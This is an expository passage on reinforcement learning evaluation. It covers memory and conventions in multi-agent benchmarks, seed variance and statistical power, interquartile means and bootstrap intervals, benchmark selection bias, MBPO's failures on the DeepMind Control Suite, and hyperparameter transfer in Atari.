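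In MPE, memory raised the return by 14.8 points in Speaker-Listener, 6.5 in Simple Reference and 2.5 in Simple Spread. The gain in Spread is harder to explain, since the agents can see where everyone is. One likely reason is that an agent observes its own velocity but not its teammates'. If it remembers their earlier positions, it can work out which landmark a teammate is heading for, just as several frames of Pong show where the ball is going.

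The information available in each task also affected how the agents coordinated. Influence over time was strongest in Speaker-Listener, where the listener depends on a narrow stream of messages. Private information flow was strongest in Spread, where agents exchange no messages. Agents used history least in Simple Reference, because each agent's partner can repeat that agent's goal to it at every step.

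Memory helped in the SMAX versions of 2s3z and 3s5z, although the open-loop test showed that a team can win the StarCraft II versions knowing only the time and each agent's identity. Both results can be true because the usual SMAC observation doesn't include the time step, but an agent with memory can count steps. If SMAX observations also omit the time step, part of the gain could come from keeping time, which would let agents follow a fixed plan more accurately. A gain from memory therefore doesn't prove that agents are inferring what they can't see. Giving the memoryless agents the time step would test whether timekeeping explains part of the gain.

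SMAX only approximates SMAC, so the audit's results may not carry over to SMAC. The agents in the audit also didn't share network weights, although many SMAC agents do.

### Did the redesign hide more from teammates?

OvercookedV2, the second version of Overcooked, deliberately hides information from one agent and shows it to another, so it should have more private information flow than the original. The share of layouts with private information flow rose from 20% in Overcooked to 82% in OvercookedV2, which supports the measure.

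The StarCraft-style maps showed no such rise, with private information flow appearing in 67% of the original maps and 67% of the SMACv2-style maps. Tessera and colleagues conclude that several of the original maps already had meaningful flow between agents and that the redesign may not have increased it as intended.

The comparison is too small to settle the question. The second 67% is two maps out of three, so a different result on a single map would have made it 33% or 100%. The comparison also counts maps without measuring how strong the flow was on each. And the audit didn't include SMACv2's extended partial observability challenge, which Ellis and colleagues designed to hide useful information from teammates. The evidence that fixed plans fail on SMACv2 is much stronger than the evidence that its standard maps make agents depend on what their teammates know.

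### Partners who agree without looking

Agents that train together can also coordinate through conventions, shared habits that work only because all the agents have learned them. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, showed how completely a convention can replace observation. In their Prediction Game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours, and the team earns a reward for accurate predictions.

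A team can get a perfect score in this game without observing anything if every agent always chooses action 2 and predicts action 2, even though the game seems to require agents to watch one another closely. To see whether agents would find such shortcuts, Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that received no observations, not even their own past actions. They then replaced two agents in each trained team with partners that followed fixed patterns.

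| Team | With memory | Without memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced by fixed partners | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind teams scored almost as well as those that could see, whose agents made little use of their observations. When the partners changed, every team's score fell by about half or more, and the agents that could see did no better than the blind ones.

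A convention is still a form of coordination. Drivers who all keep to the right avoid collisions without having to guess one another's intentions. But a high score based on a convention is no evidence that agents can understand a partner's behaviour, and the score may drop when they are paired with unfamiliar partners.

The Prediction Game makes conventions unusually easy to find, so its results don't show how often the same thing happens on standard benchmarks. The same study gives some evidence on MaBrax, where agents that received no observations still earned substantial returns with some of the robots. Memory mattered more in SMAX's SMACv2-style battles, where agents with memory clearly outperformed those without it.

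### What a task has to hide

Tessera and colleagues then changed the Prediction Game so that conventions no longer worked. They trained agents from scratch alongside two partners that cycled through their actions and started each episode at a random point in the cycle. For example, a partner might repeat the sequence 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1.

If an agent sees only that its partner's last action was 2, it can't tell whether the partner has played 2 once or twice, so the next action could be 2 or 3. An agent that remembers the last two actions can tell, because 2 then 2 is followed by 3, and 1 then 2 is followed by 2. Agents with memory learned to predict their partners well, agents without it did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks were the same kind as before, so the earlier agents could have learned from their partners but ignored them because the task didn't require it.

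An agent needs memory only if its best action depends on something it could observe earlier but can't see now. That information also has to change between episodes. If the partners had always started at the same point, agents could have learned the sequence of actions during training and followed it using only the timestep, as the open-loop teams did in SMAC.

Many tasks that seem to need memory keep the necessary information visible. In the version of Hanabi that Tessera and colleagues used, players could see the entire discard pile, so they didn't have to remember which cards had been discarded. In Speaker-Listener, the speaker can repeat its message at every step, and the listener made only moderate use of its memory.

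For teammates to depend on one another's knowledge, the missing information must also be visible to one agent and hidden from another. In Speaker-Listener, only the speaker can see the goal. In SMACv2's extended challenge, one agent can see an enemy that a teammate can't. The teammate may also need memory, because the agent that spotted the enemy may have revealed the enemy's position several steps earlier by moving or shooting.

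## Are the reported improvements larger than chance?

Some improvements are clearly larger than chance, such as DQN's large gain over the simple learners of 2012, but many are too small to tell. Researchers usually train each algorithm three to ten times per task, and the returns of those runs can differ by more than the reported improvement. When the gain is only 5% or 10%, a new set of seeds might reverse the ranking.

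### Why two runs of the same program differ

Small differences between runs with different seeds can grow because a reinforcement learning agent collects its own training data. If HalfCheetah happens to tip onto its back and still shuffles forward, much of what the agent learns next will be about moving on its back. With another seed, it may stay on its feet and learn to run.

Even two runs with the same seed can differ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) list graphics cards and machine-learning software among the sources of randomness. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines sources of randomness one at a time. Making every run identical would let others repeat a result exactly, but it wouldn't show whether the algorithm does as well with other seeds.

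*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known demonstration that random seeds alone can produce an apparent improvement. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changed only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a standard statistical test indicated they came from different distributions (p = 0.0016).

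Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split with a large difference between the groups doesn't show how often such differences occur. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already found large differences between two groups of five runs, with both DDPG and TRPO. It also mentions that several well-known code bases included a search for the best seed, which raises the score by selecting lucky runs.

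Henderson and colleagues also compared different implementations of the same algorithm and different network sizes. The table shows some of their average returns after two million steps, with five seeds each. "64, 64" means a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

| Algorithm and code | Policy network | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 64, 64 | 2,674 | 1,939 |
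| TRPO, code by Duan and colleagues | 64, 64 | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 64, 64 | 2,828 | 205 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 64, 64 | 2,790 | 2,201 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 400, 300 | 61 | −1,180 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 64, 64 | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 400, 300 | 1,419 | 5,579 |

Three programs that all implement TRPO scored between 205 and 1,939 on HalfCheetah. With the larger network, PPO performed very poorly on both tasks, but DDPG's return on HalfCheetah rose by a third. One likely reason for PPO's poor performance is that each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much, by the measure that Henderson and colleagues used. Running more seeds would give a more precise estimate of a poor TRPO baseline's score, but it wouldn't remove differences like these.

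### How many runs does a comparison need?

A standard formula gives the number of runs per algorithm, n, needed to detect a true difference Δ when the runs of each algorithm have a standard deviation of σ:

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

The constant 15.7 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and a 20% risk of missing a real one. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) is about this kind of calculation for deep reinforcement learning.

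The original TRPO code in the table above averaged 1,939 on HalfCheetah over five runs, with a standard error of 140 and therefore a standard deviation of about 140 × √5 = 313. To confirm a 10% improvement, or 194 points, a researcher would need about 15.7 × (313 / 194)² = 41 runs of each algorithm. For DDPG with the small network, whose runs varied more, the same calculation gives about 160. With five runs of each algorithm, a researcher could reliably detect only improvements of about 29% or more over TRPO. These figures are rough because five runs give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation.

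Because the formula squares the difference, halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which is about training language models by reinforcement learning, calculates the number of runs for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99.

With too few runs, even a large average difference can be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues found that the ACKTR algorithm scored 44% higher than DDPG in Walker2d with five seeds each, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

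### A hundred runs of Atari 100k

Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs had been common since DQN. The main reason is computing time, since five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of training on a single graphics card. Atari 100k needs far less computing time, but most papers on it had also used three or five runs.

To find out how much this mattered, they took five agents designed for Atari 100k and trained each one 100 times on all 26 games. They then imitated a typical paper by drawing a few runs at random from the 100 and calculating the median human-normalized score. Repeating the draw 100,000 times showed how widely a published median could vary by luck.

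The medians varied a lot, and several published medians were far above or below those expected from the 100 runs. Two of the agents, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow adapted for short training. OTR had the higher published median, but the larger set of runs suggested that DER may be better.

CURL had also appeared to beat DER, but because of an unequal comparison rather than too few runs. Its developers scored it by an agent's best results, while the usual rule takes the results at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published result, and their experiments strongly favoured DER.

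With few runs, the median is biased as well as noisy. Luck in individual games changes which games end up in the middle of the list, and this doesn't average out. For SPR, the strongest of the five agents, the expected median shifted by 0.03 between five runs and 100, compared with a total advantage of 0.08 over the agent DrQ.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" also tests how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement. It compares SPR's scores with a copy in which every score is raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, it took about 25 runs to confirm a 25% gain and about 100 to confirm a 10% gain.

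Other benchmarks had similar problems. After 200 million frames of Atari, the intervals for DQN with a newer optimiser overlapped heavily with those for C51, an agent that most researchers considered substantially better. On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On a randomly chosen Procgen game, one method had only a 40–50% chance of beating a method it was supposed to improve on. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two algorithms are equally good, though. Showing that they are requires an interval for the difference between them, and if that interval is wide, the result is inconclusive.

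### Four ways to summarise eight scores

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest. Suppose an agent plays eight games once each and gets human-normalized scores of 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 14.0. The table also includes the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which the scores fall short of 1, so lower is better.

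| Statistic | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6 / 8 | 2.2 | that seven of the eight scores are lower than this |
| Median | (0.3 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.4 | the size of every score except the middle two |
| Interquartile mean | (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 4 | 0.5 | how bad the worst two are and how good the best two are |
| Optimality gap | 3.9 / 8 | 0.49 | all progress beyond the human reference |

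Without the 14.0, the mean would be 0.51. The interquartile mean avoids this problem and uses more of the data than the median, so it needs fewer runs to detect the same improvement. But the two lowest scores could both rise to 0.2 without changing the interquartile mean. An agent's first points in Montezuma's Revenge might therefore not raise it, which is a serious omission for anyone working on exploration.

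The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Atari 100k scores for DreamerV3 and REM, two agents that learn a model of the game. DreamerV3 has the higher median, 0.575 against 0.280, but REM has the higher interquartile mean, 0.673 against 0.521. REM is also ahead of DIAMOND on the interquartile mean but behind it on the mean and the median.

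Each of these summaries is still a single number, and a different set of runs would have given a different one. A stratified bootstrap interval estimates how different. "Stratified" means that the resampling happens within each game:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the resampled scores.
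3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose the eight scores came from two runs on each of four games: 0.0 and 0.1 on the first, 0.2 and 0.3 on the second, 0.5 and 1.0 on the third, and 1.5 and 14.0 on the fourth. One resample might contain the 0.5 twice and omit the 1.0. Across all possible resamples, the interquartile mean stays between 0.35 and 0.65, while the ordinary mean can range from 0.55 to 3.85.

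In practice, two runs per game are too few. When Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against a much larger set of runs, it worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. The interval also assumes a fixed list of games, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that other games would have favoured another algorithm.

A performance profile is a graph that shows, for every score τ, the share of all runs that scored above τ, so the results don't have to be reduced to one summary. With the eight scores above, the curve is at 7/8 for τ = 0, at 4/8 for τ = 0.4, at 2/8 for τ = 1 and at 1/8 for τ = 2. If one agent's curve is above another's everywhere, that agent is better by any of the usual summaries. But curves often cross. The profile of IQN, another successor to DQN, was above Rainbow's for scores over 2 and below it for lower ones, so the better agent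 depends on whether high scores or few failures matter more. A profile also does not show which games the scores came from.

Agarwal and colleagues released a free library, rliable, that calculates all of these.

### Choosing the maps after seeing the results

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, looked for the same problems in multi-agent research. They read 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022 and recorded how each tested its algorithms. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Many did not report how often they tested the agents during training or how many test episodes they used. There was no standard number of training runs.

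These omissions make it hard to explain why QMIX's published win rates differ so much. On the MMM2 map, differences in game version and training length explained some of the variation, but papers that matched on these and every other reported detail still published different win rates.

Researchers using SMAC also choose which maps to report, and this can change how algorithms compare. Gorsane and colleagues showed this with the original data from Samvelyan and colleagues, which included five runs of each algorithm on 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX did better than the simpler VDN. But when Gorsane and colleagues picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection for a paper, the two algorithms won about equally often and VDN learned faster. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so a researcher who chooses after seeing the results has many chances to find a set that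 favors their algorithm, even with many seeds and accurate confidence intervals.

Their proposed protocol fixes most of these choices in advance:

- Train each algorithm ten times on every task, for 2 million steps if it can reuse old experience and 20 million if it can't.
- Test it on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps, and report the return as well as the win rate.
- Take the best policy found during training and test it again on 320 episodes.
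- Combine the tasks with the interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap intervals, and add performance profiles.
- Publish the settings, the code and the raw results.

They also ask the designers of each benchmark to specify a compulsory set of tasks, so that authors can't pick their own.

The third step uses each algorithm's best policy instead of its last one. This is less of a problem than in the comparison of CURL and DER, because the 320 extra episodes remove most of the luck in picking a winner and every algorithm gets the same treatment. The step still favors an algorithm that learns a good policy and then loses it. The protocol also rescales returns by the lowest and highest among the algorithms in the comparison, so adding an algorithm can change all the scores, and the rescaled scores can't be compared between papers.

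*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey with 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found little improvement. QMIX's scores still varied widely, and a fifth of the papers didn't specify how they combined their results. The share that gave the number of test episodes fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%, though in a group of 29 that is a difference of only three or four papers. Authors did choose fewer of the easy maps. Most of these papers came out before the protocol or soon after it, so the follow-up is a weak test of whether the protocol worked.

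### What a rigorous comparison would cost

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most groups can't afford to do more runs when ten aren't enough. To find out what a reliable comparison would need, they chose tasks that need very little compute, including Mountain Car, Cart-Pole and small grid worlds. They ran eight algorithms on 14 tasks about 334,000 times each and treated the results as the true values. They then drew smaller sets of runs, calculated 95% bootstrap intervals, and checked how often these missed the true values.

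When every task counted equally, the intervals became reliable only at between 50 and 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task. Even with 100 seeds, they were about 0.15 wide on average, on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. More seeds were needed when the tasks were weighted so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights suited it. Identifying the best algorithm could then take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one was better on every task.

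Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable confidence intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing as the usual handful of seeds. Based on a figure from Agarwal and colleagues, 100 runs of a single algorithm on the full set of Atari games would take over 20,000 days on one graphics card, or about 55 years. Comparing that algorithm with its rivals would require as many runs of each.

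This seems to contradict the finding of Agarwal and colleagues that ten runs per game can give good intervals. The results differ partly because Jordan and colleagues wanted the intervals for eight algorithms to all be correct at once. They also used the mean because it includes an algorithm's worst failures, which the interquartile mean leaves out. Atari 100k also has 26 games to combine, and Jordan and colleagues found that more tasks reduced the uncertainty. A researcher who wants to know whether one new agent beats one old agent on average needs fewer runs than one who wants to rank many agents.

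Faster simulators, such as the JAX version of Simple Spread, shorten each run. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents robot tasks with safety limits that run on a graphics-card version of MuJoCo, where training is up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. As the researchers added seeds, their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they settled on ten. This is expected, because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Going from ten seeds to 100 makes it only about three times narrower.

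Faster simulation helps less in Atari, where the simulator isn't the bottleneck, and researchers may use the time saved on harder tasks. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that more computing power will solve the problem, because the problem already exists with 40-year-old video games.

Another way to save money is to run fewer games. Atari-5, a subset proposed in 2022, consists of five games chosen because scores on them predict an agent's median score over the usual 57, typically to within about 10%. A group that switches to it could run about 11 times as many seeds on the same budget. The games are also fixed in advance, so nobody can pick them to suit a result. But an error of 10% is as large as many of the reported improvements, and the prediction relies on how earlier agents' scores were related. It could fail for a new agent with unusual strengths, such as one that explores much better than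 its predecessors. Atari-5 is therefore more useful for testing ideas during development than for comparing agents with similar scores.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have been quicker to adopt the new statistics than to increase the number of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals. Peng and colleagues report stratified bootstrap intervals for Atari 100k, using five seeds.

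*ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used rliable and five seeds to test a new alternative to PPO on 40 Atari games and six MuJoCo tasks. The new method ranked first on both benchmarks by the interquartile mean and the median. When the learning rate was raised to about three times its usual value, PPO's score fell by 54.5% and the new method's by only 0.9%. This second result is more convincing because five seeds are much better evidence for a gap that large than for first place in a close ranking.

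Other papers still use three seeds. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (Wang, Deng and Ren, 2025) compared its method with six others on nine SMAC maps and reported the median win rate, which with three runs is just the middle result. On the hardest maps, its method won far more often than the others. That gap is less likely to be luck, but it could still reflect how well the other methods were tuned.

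At the other extreme, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 seeds for each version of its algorithm and reports how likely a new run is to succeed. If all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for that probability is 93% to 100%. If three out of three runs succeed, the same formula gives 44% to 100%, so the method could still fail about half the time.

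## Does a better algorithm on one benchmark stay better on another?

Often it doesn't. Rankings have reversed when researchers changed the task suite, the amount of training, the choice of games or the algorithms' settings. In the clearest case, an algorithm that did very well on Gym's MuJoCo tasks learned nothing on several similar tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite.

### The same physics engine, opposite results

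The algorithm is Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced as a way to learn from less experience. It trains SAC, one of the standard baselines for robot control, mostly on imagined data:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores each state, action, reward and next state.
2. A group of networks learns from this record to predict the reward and next state.
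3. The algorithm picks stored states, lets the current policy choose an action in each, and uses the networks to predict what would happen.
4. SAC trains on a mixture of real and imagined steps.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compared SAC with MBPO, which trains SAC partly on data generated by a learned model, using the same settings and six seeds per task. Generated data made up 95% of each training batch in the paper's version of MBPO. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks tested. On six of fifteen Control Suite tasks, it never did better than a random policy, although SAC learned all six. On the other nine, it ranged from about as good as SAC to clearly slower. ALM, which adds generated data to DDPG, also failed on the six tasks but did well without that data.

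MBPO had about a thousand citations by late 2024, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two studies that had tried it on the Control Suite. Computing time may be one reason. They estimate that the original code would have taken over 100 days on one graphics card to run the six tasks MBPO failed. Their faster version took about four days.

They tested several possible explanations:

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
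|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate predictions | Replace the networks with the simulator itself | MBPO learned, but didn't consistently beat SAC on four of six tasks |
| Runaway estimates of the return | Add a layer that limits them | Steadier estimates, but no consistent advantage over SAC |
| Networks that lose the ability to learn | Reset SAC's networks every 20,000 steps | Large gains on two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better |
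| Poor settings | 441 training runs on two tasks | No consistent improvement |

MBPO's predictions were poor on the failed tasks. The typical error stayed above 25% of the size of the quantity being predicted, compared with well below 25% on Gym. In the two hopping tasks it was above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for everything. But even perfect predictions didn't restore MBPO's advantage, so Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental.

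### A repair that worked on five tasks out of seven

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's own follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), undermines that conclusion by tracing most of the failures to two design choices in MBPO's networks.

The first is that the networks are trained to predict the next state and the reward together, minimizing the total error. Control Suite rewards lie between 0 and 1, while other quantities can be much larger. Suppose a joint's velocity is around 10 and the reward is 0.5. A 10% error in the velocity adds 1 to the squared error, but predicting a reward of zero adds only 0.25, so training does little to correct the reward predictions. In a task where a humanoid must stand up, the predicted rewards clustered near zero even though the real data contained much higher ones. SAC trained mostly on these predictions, so it learned that no action would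 bring much reward.

The second is that the networks predict the change in the state instead of the next state itself. This is common and works well when movement is smooth, but it made predictions much more uncertain in the humanoid task.

The fix rescales the rewards and states to similar ranges and predicts the next state directly. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks where it had failed and kept its good results on Gym. The first paper reported six failures, while the follow-up reports seven. Neither change was enough alone. Two later methods related to MBPO, which discard uncertain predictions or rely on them less, also failed on the humanoid task until they were given the same fix.

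The repaired version still fails on the two hopping tasks. Removing the foot's contact sensor, whose reading changes abruptly on landing, let it match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

So imagined data can help on the Control Suite, as DreamerV3's strong results there had already suggested. It is less clear why an imperfect model beat SAC here when a perfect one often couldn't, though the two experiments used different sets of tasks. The repaired version was also compared with SAC only on the seven failed tasks, so we don't know whether it is better on the rest of the suite. The case against relying on Gym alone is stronger. MBPO's reward predictions had a serious flaw for years, and researchers had no reason to look for it because MBPO scored well on Gym.

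### Two robots called Hopper

Gym and the Control Suite differ in many ways, including the robots' joints, the rewards and the way the simulator advances time. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) limited the comparison to one robot, the Hopper. They ran three algorithms with 30 seeds each on Gym's version, the Control Suite's version, and a modified Gym version in which episodes continue after a fall.

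| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, episodes continue after a fall | Control Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learned to hop | about the same | struggled |
| MBPO | as good as SAC or better | struggled | no reward |
| ALM | as good as SAC or better | about the same | no reward |

Ending the episode after a fall seems to matter a lot for MBPO but not for ALM, so it can't explain both failures. The Control Suite's Hopper also has an extra joint in its torso, and it has to stand up before it earns any reward.

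A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, also behaved differently on the two benchmarks. It learns without a reward, by finding "skills" different enough for a second network to tell apart. The original paper reported a variety of hops and other movements on Gym's Hopper. When Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Control Suite, the robot moved straight into a different pose for each skill and held it. Poses are easy to tell apart, and the robot can hold one on the floor because the Control Suite doesn't end the episode when it falls. The variety of movement in the original paper therefore depended partly on Gym's rule that a fall ends the episode.

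Voelcker and colleagues accept that the differences are unsurprising in a narrow sense, since the tasks have different bodies and rewards. They object to papers that treat success on one version of Hopper as evidence that an algorithm can learn to hop.

### A longer or shorter training run

Atari allows a cleaner test because researchers can keep the same games and change only the amount of training. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) trained DQN and six of its successors both on the Atari 100k benchmark and with the usual budget of 200 million frames.

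One of the six is the dueling network, from 2016. It splits its estimate of the return into two parts, one for how good the situation is and one for how much each action improves or worsens it. C51, QR-DQN and IQN are more ambitious. They estimate how likely each possible return is, where DQN estimates only the average. These methods lead with long training, but they have more to learn, and on Atari 100k the dueling network had by far the highest median human-normalized score:

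| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Double-Q | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

Double-Q and C51, however, have slightly higher mean scores than the dueling network. Their leads are about as large as the standard errors, so the three are effectively tied. The dueling network did better in games where scores were low or middling, and the other two must have made up the difference with high scores in a few games.

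Korkmaz argues that researchers picked the wrong baselines for years because they assumed that the algorithm that does best with long training would also do best with short training. The main example is DrQ, which adds randomly altered copies of the screen to the training data. Its developers reported an 82% gain over a version of Rainbow tuned for Atari 100k. But DrQ is built on the dueling network, and they hadn't tested that network alone as a baseline. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over it at 11%. A later re-implementation of DrQ, which Agarwal and colleagues ran with a different number of seeds, did worse than the dueling network.

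This is a fair criticism of the 82% figure, because a comparison with Rainbow can't show how much the altered screens contributed. The table is weaker evidence that the dueling network is the best of the seven, because Korkmaz gave every algorithm the settings from the DrQ paper, which were chosen for an agent built on the dueling network. C51 might have done better with settings of its own.

Korkmaz also proves that such reversals can happen in principle. The proof uses a simplified setting in which the agent estimates returns as a weighted sum of d features. Over K episodes, the reward lost compared with perfect play grows roughly like

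d√K + √d · I · K

where I measures how badly the features fit the problem. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of the poor fit. A larger model has a higher d and a lower I.

A small model might have d = 10 and I = 0.01, and a large one d = 100 and I = 0.0001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a loss of about 1,300 for the small model and 10,000 for the large one. After 100 million episodes, it gives 3.3 million for the small model and 1.1 million for the large one. The small model has the lower loss until about 8.6 million episodes, when the loss from its poor fit begins to outweigh the benefit of its faster learning.

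The theorem shows that some problems have this kind of reversal, but not that Atari games are among them. It also doesn't justify Korkmaz's stronger statement that long-run results carry no relevant information about short training. The experiments are better evidence about Atari, and even in them the ranking doesn't reverse completely, since DQN has the lowest score in every column.

### Choosing the games

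Rainbow usually beats DQN by a wide margin on the full set of Atari games. Castro compared the two on several smaller sets, with five seeds per game, and found that the ranking depended heavily on which games were chosen. An algorithm that is weaker overall can still rank first on a set made up mostly of the games it wins. The choice of SMAC maps had a similar effect on the ranking of QMIX and VDN.

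The choice of games can cause trouble even when it isn't deliberate. Korkmaz points out that the 26 games of Atari 100k were chosen partly because either SimPLe, the algorithm introduced with the benchmark, or Rainbow did well on them. Later researchers who adopted the benchmark used the same games.

A much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), estimated how often testing on fewer datasets changes which algorithm comes first. It ranked ten algorithms that learn offline from recorded data, first on 57 robot-control and navigation datasets and then on thousands of random subsets of them. A different algorithm came first in 25% of subsets with 10 datasets, 21% with 15, 15% with 20 and about 10% with 25. These figures count only cases in which the new winner led by both the interquartile mean and the optimality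 gap.

These rates apply to random subsets, and a researcher who searches for a favourable subset can do much better. Among the subsets Omi and colleagues drew, each of three algorithms came clearly first on at least one subset of 10 to 12 datasets. Many published comparisons use no more datasets than that. The figures may not apply exactly to agents that collect their own experience. The leading algorithms in the study also had similar scores, which makes a change of winner more likely.

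### Choosing the settings

A new algorithm can also win because its developers tuned it more carefully than its rival. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns SimPLe, the agent that trains on its own predictions of the screen. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) reported in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* that, in more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe's score. They had tuned Rainbow for a million decisions, but the comparison used 100,000.

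van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, found this result surprising. Like DQN, Rainbow trains repeatedly on a memory of past experience. If an agent had a perfect model and asked it what follows a stored state and action, the answer would be the next state already in memory. Replaying the memory should therefore be at least as useful as an imperfect model, as long as the model is used only to generate steps from states the agent has visited. The argument fits SimPLe loosely, because SimPLe follows its predictions for up to 50 steps. A model can also predict the result of an action the agent never tried, which may be why MBPO beats SAC on Gym.

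To test the idea, van Hasselt and colleagues changed Rainbow's settings for short training. The original updates its network once every four decisions and uses the rewards from three steps at a time. The new version updates after every decision and uses ten steps, according to Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. It outscored SimPLe with less computation. *Improving Experience Replay through Modeling of Similar Transitions' Sets* (2021) reports that Rainbow used 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones.

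Kaiser and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper that this comparison had used scores from their first draft, which they had since improved. With the newer scores, SimPLe did better on 13 of the 26 games and the retuned Rainbow on the other 13. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) also found no clear winner between SimPLe and a separately retuned Rainbow, but Rainbow finished training within a day while SimPLe took more than three weeks. SimPLe's large advantage in sample efficiency had disappeared without any change to Rainbow's basic algorithm, much as tuned QMIX later caught up with its successors in StarCraft.

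This would be a smaller problem if good settings worked everywhere. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this with about 108,000 training runs. They varied 12 settings, including the learning rate and batch size, for two Atari agents on 26 games, with five seeds each. They trained the agents for 100,000 decisions in some runs and 40 million frames in others.

The study measures how well a setting transfers by ranking its possible values in each situation and calculating how far each value moves up or down the ranking. Suppose three batch sizes rank first, second and third in one game and third, second and first in another. The first and last values move two places, the most possible, so each counts as 1. The middle value doesn't move, so it counts as 0. The score is the average, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A score of 0 means that the order never changes. Values whose results overlap share a rank,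 so small differences don't inflate the score.

- **Between agents**, the best values mostly stayed the same. This is weak evidence of transfer in general, because both agents are close relatives of DQN.
- **Between training budgets**, they mostly changed. Even a small constant in the optimiser, which is there mainly to prevent numerical errors, had a different best value with longer training.
- **Between games**, they changed the most. The order of the batch sizes in Kangaroo was roughly the reverse of the order in Gopher.

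Researchers often tune an algorithm on three to five games and then use the same settings for all the games. These results suggest that the choice of those few games can affect the final ranking. But the score measures only the order of the values, not how many points an agent loses with second-best settings.

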